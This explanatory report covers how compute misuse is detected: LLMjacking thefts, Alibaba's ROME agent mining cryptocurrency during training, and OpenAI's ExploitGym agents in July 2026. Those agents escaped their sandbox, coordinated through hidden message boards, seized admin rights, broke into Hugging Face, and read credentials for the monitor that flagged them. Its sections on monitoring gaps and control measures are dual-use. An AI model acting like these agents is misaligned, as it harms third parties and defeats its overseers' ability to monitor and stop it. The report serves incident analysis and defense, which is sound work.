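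Obtaining enough computing for a large training run would therefore require a fraud like Parks's on a far larger scale, unless somebody divided the run between providers. At his average rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 26 years. To finish one in eight months, a fraudster would need some 12,000 connected accelerators, 40 times what Parks had on average, and would have to keep them without paying $139 million in bills. Parks's success doesn't show that a provider would grant such a request because of a story about an online school. A suspension would also be a much bigger setback, because the fraudster could resume from saved weights only after persuading somebody to provide another cluster of that size.

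None of this would hinder a day's fine-tuning on eight chips, which needs about one part in 9,000 of what Parks used.

Running copies of a finished model is more like mining, since each copy can work without the others. But each copy needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. A free account with 8 gigabytes has room for at most 4 billion weights, or a few times more if they are compressed. The smallest accounts could therefore run only small models, and slowly. To run a larger model, the customer would have to request accelerators, which gives the provider a chance to question the customer before the copy starts.

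If the provider agrees, the copies have the advantages of both patterns. Eight chips are too few to stand out at a large provider, and closing one account would not affect copies running on others. If the weights are also stored elsewhere, a customer who returned as quickly as Parks did would have a new copy running within a day. The provider would have to find all the related accounts at about the same time to contain the copies. The publications on Parks and PurpleUrchin do not describe any provider doing that.

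Unpaid bills were also a warning sign in the fraud cases, but they might be absent when a customer is running a model copy. Parks's mining could never have paid his bills, but this customer may have other money, and eight accelerators cost about $11,500 a month at the price used here. If the customer paid on time, the provider could only ask what the machines were for. Parks had to invent a school, but this customer could truthfully say they were running a language model, as many legitimate customers do.

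## Stolen access to hosted AI models

Stealing access to a powerful model that is already running is usually easier than renting accelerators or obtaining the weights. The companies that own the strongest models keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an *API*, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests and receive answers. Each request carries an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can send requests at the account owner's expense.

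*LLMjacking* means running large language models at someone else's expense in this way. The term also covers using a model server that its owner has left open to the internet, which may not require a key. Sysdig, the company that uncovered PurpleUrchin, coined the word in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raises the company's first estimate of what a thief could cost a victim from over $46,000 a day to more than $100,000 a day for the newer models of the time. Sysdig calculated these figures rather than taking them from actual bills. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed were for role-play, so most of the harm was financial and fell on the victims.

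### The incidents of 2026

Two years later, victims were receiving bills of that size. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on several break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's main figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss. The figures therefore describe large cases that Google selected, which may be far from typical.

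Some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. If all the costs came from those eight hours, the bill grew by about $2,000 a minute. Some may have come from other days, since Google could otherwise have given a much higher figure for the worst single day.

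The press coverage of Google's report gives sums of money but not how long the thefts took to detect. The only evidence of how some of the thefts ended is indirect. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the theft and revoked their keys. Since there were several outages, the service must have resumed between them, presumably with other victims' keys.

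METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. The thieves used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The models' developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR had no growing bill to alert it. Antipov (2026), in *$600.000 улетели в трубу*, reports that researchers attributed the anomalies to planned tests. A thief's fine-tuning job in an AI company's account could also go unnoticed if staff mistook it for planned work.

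A logistics group in Singapore noticed much sooner. In June 2026, its infrastructure team found access keys and a large virtual machine that nobody had requested. According to Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026), a marketing case study by the firm that investigated, the machine ran for roughly nine hours and the team's response took under two. The team therefore probably noticed the machine seven to nine hours after it started. The attacker had not yet loaded anything onto it. A criminal marketplace had offered the stolen login a month earlier, but nobody at the company knew.

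Victims sometimes first learn of the theft from the company that sold them the access. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an intruder who got into test workspaces at Comet, which makes tools for evaluating AI applications, between 24 and 26 October and obtained 29 API keys. Comet learned of this from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who got no such warning and found out in April from a $25,000 bill.

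### Gateways and open servers

Many companies use several models and send all their requests through a *gateway*, a program that holds the keys for each model provider. An intruder who takes over the gateway can use all those keys. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) examined such attacks for Microsoft, including some on a gateway called LiteLLM. The attackers collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency.

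A hijacked gateway makes the theft harder for the model provider to spot, because the intruder's requests can arrive from the customer's usual address with the customer's key. If the intruder also mines cryptocurrency, the mining might still be detected, but tools that detect miners would not catch an intruder who only used the models.

Other companies run models on their own servers and sometimes leave them open to anyone. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 open servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models. Strangers find these servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's decoy that looked like a model server but only returned stored answers. A public search service listed it within three hours, and an hour later somebody was testing what it could do.

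Symantec used another decoy to capture the instructions of an AI agent that looks for open models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that the agent has no model of its own. Its operators send the instructions to somebody else's model, which is supposed to plan and direct attacks on further victims, including stealing passwords and installing cryptocurrency miners. The instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. A day later, the decoy received a second request with a script for installing a miner.

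The decoy did not carry out any of this, so Symantec's finding is evidence of what the operators intended, not of how often the agent succeeds. It also doesn't measure how long detection takes, because a decoy has no legitimate users and every request to it is suspicious from the start. The owner of a real server would have to distinguish such requests from ordinary ones. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the decoy received over 127,000 requests in all.

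The owner of an open server also lacks some of the usual warnings. A company that owns the machine gets no per-token bill, and it may notice only that the model has become slow. There may also be no key to revoke.

### What can reveal the theft

The earliest warning can come before the thief sends any requests to a model. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, writes that the victims in several of the incidents in Google's report had never activated the model services that the attackers used. The attackers had to activate them, and the cloud provider's activity log normally records that change at once, so an automatic rule can raise an alert within minutes. False alarms would be rare at a company that has no use for these services, and Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. The rule does not help a company that already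 uses the model the thief wants.

A change to the logging settings is another early sign. Customers of Amazon's model service can choose to store the full text of requests and answers. Sysdig saw attackers turn this off, but Amazon's general activity log still recorded each later call and the model it went to. An alert for this change could also fire within minutes, and few legitimate users have a reason to turn the logging off. Sysdig had previously seen attackers check the setting and leave an account alone if logging was on, so full logging may deter some thieves.

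Once the requests begin, the account's owner can look for unfamiliar locations, models the company has never used, and activity at odd hours. A rule for any of these could fire on the first request, but it needs a record of what is normal for that account. A company with staff in many countries will get more false alarms from such rules, and a thief inside its gateway may not trigger the location rule. Researchers quoted by MSSP Alert say this kind of theft is harder to spot than a cryptocurrency miner because the thief only calls the model, which legitimate users also do.

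A sudden jump in volume is easier to see. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case studied by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, many of them apparently from paying customers of a resale service, before a limit on the rate of requests slowed the attacker down. A rate limit works within seconds or minutes because nobody has to recognise the theft first. It reduces the loss without ending it, and attackers have found ways around it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker in Google's report who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts so that no single account stayed at its limit. A limit on the whole organisation's use would be harder to avoid this way.

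Spending alerts usually come later because the provider must first add up the usage and publish a total, which must then cross a threshold the customer chose. If new totals appeared every eight hours, for example, a theft would continue for four hours on average, and eight at worst, before it showed up in the figures. The table applies the eight-hour delay to four cases, assuming costs built up evenly.

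| Case | Charges | Period | Average per hour | Bill after eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $600,000 (value of free credits) | three weeks | $1,200 | $9,500 |
| Small software team in Mexico | $82,000 | two days | $1,700 | $14,000 |
| Victim described by MSSP Alert | $30,000 | three hours | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Jet Night supplier's victim | nearly $1 million | eight hours, if it all came from the burst | $125,000 | $1 million |

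*A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes the second case. The team normally paid $180 a month, and the thief spent that much, on average, in a little over six minutes. Almost any spending threshold would have worked for this team, so its loss would have depended on the delay in the billing data. Choosing a threshold is harder for a heavy user such as METR, where the theft averaged about $29,000 a day, because an organisation that runs large experiments might spend that much on an ordinary day.

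A spending cap, unlike an alert, cuts off requests automatically. Google recommends caps, along with quotas for each model, keys that work only for certain models, searches for keys that staff have accidentally published, and login methods that resist phishing. However, a cap can also shut down the customer's legitimate products. If it relies on the same delayed totals as the alert, a fast thief can spend far more than the limit before requests stop.

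According to Okta, which sells login systems, some AI providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove the stored payment card without waiting for the customer to respond. Okta gives no figures for how often this works. An automatic response may be the only one fast enough to stop misuse of a leaked key. In the tests described in Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers deliberately published keys, and an attacker's script tried one in less than ten minutes.

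### Stolen access and stolen weights

When someone steals access to a hosted model, the weights stay on the host's machines. Every request passes through those machines, so the host can count requests, check them for dangerous content and refuse further ones. Revoking a key stops everyone who uses it. These conditions are unusually good for detection, but in the cases above it still took hours in Singapore and weeks at METR.

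Revoking a stolen key limits the victim's bill but does less to protect other people. A reseller can move its customers to another stolen key, as Jet Night apparently did, and a person who wants help with an attack may need only a few answers, too few to trigger a volume or spending alert. The host can still prevent that harm by checking each request before the model answers it, but banning the abuser is difficult because the requests appear to come from an honest customer.

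If a thief copies a model's weights and runs them on other machines, the owner can't see what the copy is doing or switch it off. The copy doesn't need a key, its requests don't reach the owner's servers, and it adds no charges to the owner's account that could trigger a spending alert. The owner might notice the weights being stolen, but after that only whoever runs the new hardware could stop the copy, and the thief may own that hardware.

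The open servers are partway between the two situations. An owner who notices strangers using the model can block them from that server, but an agent like the one Symantec found would look for another. Many of these servers run models whose weights are free to download, so anyone could still get the model after a server closed.

A thief who copies a model's weights gives up the host's computing capacity. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case sent about 1,700 requests a second to machines that someone else had already bought and connected. Serving that many requests from a copied model would take many accelerators, and a cloud provider could notice an order of that size. One copy on eight accelerators would be much slower, but no host would check its answers.

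## Labs surprised by their own agents: Alibaba's ROME and OpenAI in July 2026

A lab that runs agents on its own machines is better placed to notice misuse than a cloud provider or the victim of a stolen key, because it has records of what each agent did. Alibaba and OpenAI have both described agents that used the lab's computers in ways nobody had asked for. Both labs had warnings that they did not understand at first.

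### ROME's mining during training

ROME is an agent for programming tasks. Alibaba trained it partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The agent wrote commands and ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep it from affecting other machines. The team's software could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, with rules for what each could reach on the network.

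*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME's developers learned that the agent had gone beyond those limits. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and treated the violations as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by an intruder or misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic.

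These were reasonable guesses, since mining traffic from a server usually means that somebody has hijacked it. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The odd traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. Although no task had called for either, the agent had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let somebody there get around the firewall's rules on incoming traffic.

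The developers do not say how long detection took. The only time they give is "early one morning", and they do not say how often the violations recurred, how much GPU time the mining used or how they stopped it. The firewall may well have reacted within seconds of the first forbidden connection, but the team recognised the cause only after violations in several runs, which could have taken days or weeks.

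The team needed both firewall records and training logs to find the cause. The firewall records showed which server had sent the traffic and when, but only the training logs showed what the agent was doing at that moment. A cloud provider hosting a customer's agent would normally have only the firewall records. It could have warned the customer about a possible break-in, but it could not have told that the customer's own agent was responsible.

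If the agent had used the same GPUs for training instead of mining, this firewall might have had nothing to flag.

### What the agents at OpenAI were after

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents left notes for one another in the store and found ways to reach the internet through it. Some of them guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke into its systems to look. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who concluded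 that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part. The agents were not secretly training a model, and OpenAI does not report that they copied their own weights to other machines, an ability that researchers test separately. They ran on computers that OpenAI had assigned to the evaluation, so there were no missing GPUs or unexpected bills to reveal the activity.

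OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, the usual ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often released products misbehave, but better evidence of how quickly a lab notices, because OpenAI did have security monitoring and on-call staff in its research environment.

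### The timeline at OpenAI

The table combines the dates in OpenAI's technical report. Clock times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the message board | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
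| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store and scanned the research network | An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they let continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Opened a security incident, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | Put a rebuilt store into service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
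| 8 July | Regained internet access at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01 | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and regained administrator rights over the store | |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained control of a research cluster | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
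| 20 July | | Connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and blocked ExploitGym |
| 23 July | | Had reports that all work involving the model family was shut down |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | | Found and shut down one more version of the model |

How long OpenAI took to notice depends on which event counts as the start. The next table gives the number of days from each plausible starting point.

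| Starting point | Until the alert of 19 July | Until the reported shutdown on 23 July | Until the last version was shut down on 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | 68 | 72 | 78 |
| First internet access through the store, 26 May | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| Network-scan alert, 27 June | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| Internet access regained, 8 July | 11½ | 15 | 21 |
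| First secrets from Hugging Face's machines, 11 July | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Decisive alert, 19 July | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The most sensible starting point for timing the attack on Hugging Face is 8 July, because OpenAI had just rebuilt the store and the agents had to find a new way out. They obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's machines a little over three days later. OpenAI began stopping the runs more than eight days after that, so its monitoring clearly failed the timing test.

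For the misuse of OpenAI's own systems, 26 May is a better starting date, which makes the delay 54 days. This longer period includes several related episodes in different training and evaluation runs, rather than one continuous attack.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI was slow to detect the misuse or slow to respond. A team inside the company saw forbidden internet access at about the time it began, but the people in charge of security incidents did not detect the problem until nearly eight weeks later. The response then took hours. If the first team's observation counts as detection, those eight weeks were a delay in responding rather than in detecting. The timing test gives the same result either way, because it uses only the total time taken to detect and respond.

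Agents gained administrator rights on 26 June, but OpenAI did not notice for nine days, until the agents' heavy use made the store fail. Agents that used the store less heavily might have kept those rights for longer. OpenAI had a rebuilt store running within five and a half hours of opening an incident, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The agents kept working during that time. By 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they controlled a machine underneath their container, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials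 to interfere with the monitoring.

The alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The network-scan alert and the store's failure had also come at weekends. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause of the delays, so the timing may be a coincidence, though it seems to fit Schwartau's warning about weekends.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems almost six days before OpenAI's decisive alert. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in security data. The system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. Writing on Thursday 16 July, the company said only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and gave no clock time.

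Hugging Face later reported that the last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, from skybrian-links, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

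This agrees well with OpenAI's records, which show that secrets were first taken from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, 58 hours before the last action. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face took at least 43 hours to detect the intrusion and then at most 14 hours to cut it off. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the secrets were first taken.

Even so, Hugging Face was too slow to prevent the theft. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of its machines to having administrator access across several clusters. They took four private code repositories and got into five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. According to noze, Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for customers.

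Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze writes that the company did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have. This fits the first account if the company connected the signals late, perhaps only on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious signals did not reliably do so before.

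After the attack, Hugging Face's staff used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the days they would have expected. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to set up an openly available model on their own machines. Defenders who need such an analysis to decide what to shut down would benefit from having a model ready in advance.

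Hugging Face still did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI read the disclosure and got in touch the next day, but only to ask about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked for help in revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and that the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in its records of the attack. If Hugging Face's staff had found that name by 17 July, one question about the attack's origin could have revealed the link three days earlier.

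Blocking the agents at Hugging Face did not stop them elsewhere. From 13 to 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

### Why the early warnings did not stop the runs

Every warning at OpenAI reached somebody, but what the internal team saw in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the package store's failure in July. It is unclear whether the team never reported it or the report got lost.

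The responders on 27 June traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and could see that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing what the test requires. Staff at METR had similarly attributed a thief's use of their API key to planned tests.

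Nearly every agent behaves suspiciously in a hacking test, so suspicious behaviour alone is weak evidence of a problem. Checking whether the agent was attacking its assigned target would have been more useful. Scanning OpenAI's research network was outside the task, whatever the agent hoped to gain from it.

On 5 July, the responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator rights, and they repaired the store as they would have after an ordinary break-in. They removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. When the evaluations resumed, the agents looked for another route and found one. They still faced tasks they could not solve, and their training had rewarded persistence and unintended shortcuts. The repairs might have been enough against an intruder with only one way in.

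Alibaba's team had also first looked for a network fault or an outside intruder. In both cases the alert was correct, and the obvious fix might have helped for a while. But the model was the cause, and it would keep causing trouble until someone stopped or retrained it.

OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, uses the stronger wording "should have".

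OpenAI had a tool that might have made the warnings easier to interpret. *Chain-of-thought monitoring* uses AI to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and to flag signs of trouble. OpenAI was already applying it to most of its internal coding agents and to many training runs, but not to these evaluations. One agent, for example, wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked login and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and then that it still had a goal to reach.

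OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and adjusting the monitors it used in its review to catch this kind of behaviour. The monitors might take longer to flag new kinds of misbehaviour.

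### Finding every running version of the model

After the 19 July alert, OpenAI had to find out where the research model was still running. Labs save a model's weights at many points during training. Each saved version, or *checkpoint*, can run on its own, and researchers may train further models from it.

By 23 July, four days after the alert, OpenAI had received reports that all work involving the model family had been shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of this work had continued after the reported shutdown. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another of the family's checkpoints, which had been receiving little traffic.

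These are long delays for a lab that owned the weights, had access to the computers and wanted the model stopped. Only a few staff had been using the model, and nobody was trying to hide it. OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool for finding and halting evaluations by type of agent or task, so the responders in July presumably had to search in a more piecemeal way. A checkpoint with little traffic uses little computing power, so it would be easy to overlook.

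The ten-day delay shows that a company's first report of a complete shutdown can be wrong. It doesn't measure how long a harmful copy could survive an urgent search, because OpenAI doesn't report that the last checkpoint did any damage, and the checkpoint may have been a lower priority than repairing the cluster. The search would be harder on machines the company did not own.

Cutting connections was much faster than finding every checkpoint. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment where the agents had been running and prevented ExploitGym from starting. These steps did not require a complete list of models, but they interrupted a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider halt that covered advanced models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools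 with internet access. Staff then had to check these jobs one at a time before restarting them. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Stopping a model does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 parts of the store that agents had used as message boards. If responders had shut down only the research model, other agents could have continued from where it left off.

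### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers and a human response. In the first layer, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything worrying to an AI reviewer, then to an AI agent that investigates, and finally to a more thorough automated investigation. The later stages can examine the agent's actions and written reasoning over a whole session. Starting with a check that uses little computing makes it practical to monitor everything, though in August OpenAI still estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

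The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a newer and more capable model, they cover every use of tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

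If both targets were met, the response would take about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. An hour would still have been too slow to prevent all the harm at Hugging Face, because live credentials from its machines were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first secrets came out. But the agents did not run their first command on one of those machines until 11 hours later, and a pause within an hour would have prevented that and everything after it. The hour does not include the time the monitors take to notice a problem.

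On 27 June, the run continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run that sets off a serious alert is supposed to stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong. This should reduce delays in stopping runs but interrupt more legitimate work. The number of extra interruptions depends on the false-positive rate, which OpenAI's August announcement does not give. The rule also can't prevent a tired responder from dismissing a real alert as false.

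OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and in the long term it aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Google similarly concluded that cryptocurrency miners call for an automatic response.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of testing with deep access to the company's systems revealed several new weaknesses in its monitoring. The findings apply to the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the changes then under way.

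The new monitoring may also have less readable reasoning to check. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. The detectors in the first layer don't depend on written reasoning, so they may be less affected. The reviewers above them would have to rely more on what an agent does, but OpenAI staff saw what the agents were doing in June and let them continue.

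## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Hugging Face cut off its intruders on 13 July but did not learn until 20 July that they were OpenAI's agents. A cloud provider that discovers misuse can also struggle to identify who is responsible, because the name on the account may be false. *Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules are meant to prevent this by requiring businesses to establish who a customer is before serving them, and to keep checking afterwards. Banks already have to do this, mainly to hinder money laundering. Researchers and the US government have tried to extend the rules to companies that rent out computing power.

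### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how the United States could introduce such a scheme. At the time, no US rule required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to providers with enough AI chips to train one of the most powerful models, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. These providers would have to check a customer only if the customer's total use was going to pass a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for the strongest models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as developers learned to get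 the same results with less computing, or raise it if society became better at handling powerful models.

The provider would use its billing records to keep a running total of each customer's computing use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because most customers either stay far below such a threshold or plan to exceed it from the start. Anyone who wants thousands of connected GPUs normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider could do the check before training begins.

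The warnings would matter for customers who did not order everything in advance. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the chips run at the speed used in the earlier examples. A customer with 100,000 chips would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after 23, leaving the provider six days to complete the check. If the customer had 10,000 chips, the provider would have 58 days after the second warning. Six days is enough to ask for company documents, though perhaps not to investigate a chain of shell companies.

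In practice, the warnings would probably come earlier in the project. The billing total includes experiments as well as the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may use two to four times as much computing as the final run. If the experiments came first, a customer planning a final run of 10^26 operations could reach the threshold before starting it.

For the check, a company would give the provider its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify its key staff and every *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would compare these details with government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for.

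The provider would then watch for use that did not fit the customer's stated purpose, and keep records of the customers it had accepted or refused. It would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. A customer might match the profile because it was on a US sanctions or export-control list, had unexplained funding, or requested far more computing power than the strongest existing models needed. If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the provider to pause or end the service.

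Egan and Heim also want the government to fine providers that deliberately ignore their duties, citing the experience of banks. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. The number of reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

The scheme would miss most of the misuse described so far. Charles Parks's $3.5 million fraud would have stayed far below the threshold, and so would any fine-tuning job on eight chips. The proposal also leaves inference for later work, so it would not cover someone running an unauthorised copy of a finished model. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little computing, but argue that monitoring every AI job would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

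### What providers could do with their records

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and enforcing rules. Good security makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Records of who used which machines help investigators trace an incident. Before giving a customer access to the machines for a large training run, a provider could verify the customer's claims by asking for proof that the customer had notified the government of the run.

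A provider could enforce the rules without closing the account, by slowing a job down or withholding some of the machines while it asks questions, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. This is useful when alarms are often false. Slowing an honest customer's job for a day does less damage than ending it, so the provider can act on weaker evidence.

Most of the information needed for these roles already exists. Besides billing records and telemetry, providers usually have a customer's telephone number, bank details and tax number. They can also see the networks and time zones people log in from, and their devices' language settings. Some providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud.

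Customers can fake many of these details, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. A provider could do this for the few customers able to train a frontier model, but it would be impractical for everyone who rents eight chips.

### The US rules since 2021

The first US order on the subject, Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021, was about hackers rather than AI. Hackers abroad had been renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain their records. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. IaaS is the rental of computers on which customers run their own software.

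Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, extended these rules to AI training. It told the Commerce Department to require providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking, and to ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked their own customers. Until the department chose its own criteria, the order set the threshold for a large model at 10^26 training operations. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported this threshold as imperfect but useful, because it excluded the models that existed then and would cover the next generation.

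The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. Providers would collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every customer, including those on free trials. They would have to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could choose its own verification method, as long as it led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

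A provider would also have to plan for customers whose identity it could not verify. It might refuse to open the account, or monitor it more closely while the checks continued. The department asked for comments on whether customers should be able to use an account before verification was complete. This matters for small jobs such as fine-tuning, for which a day's access is enough.

The proposed rule did not contain the 10^26 figure. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

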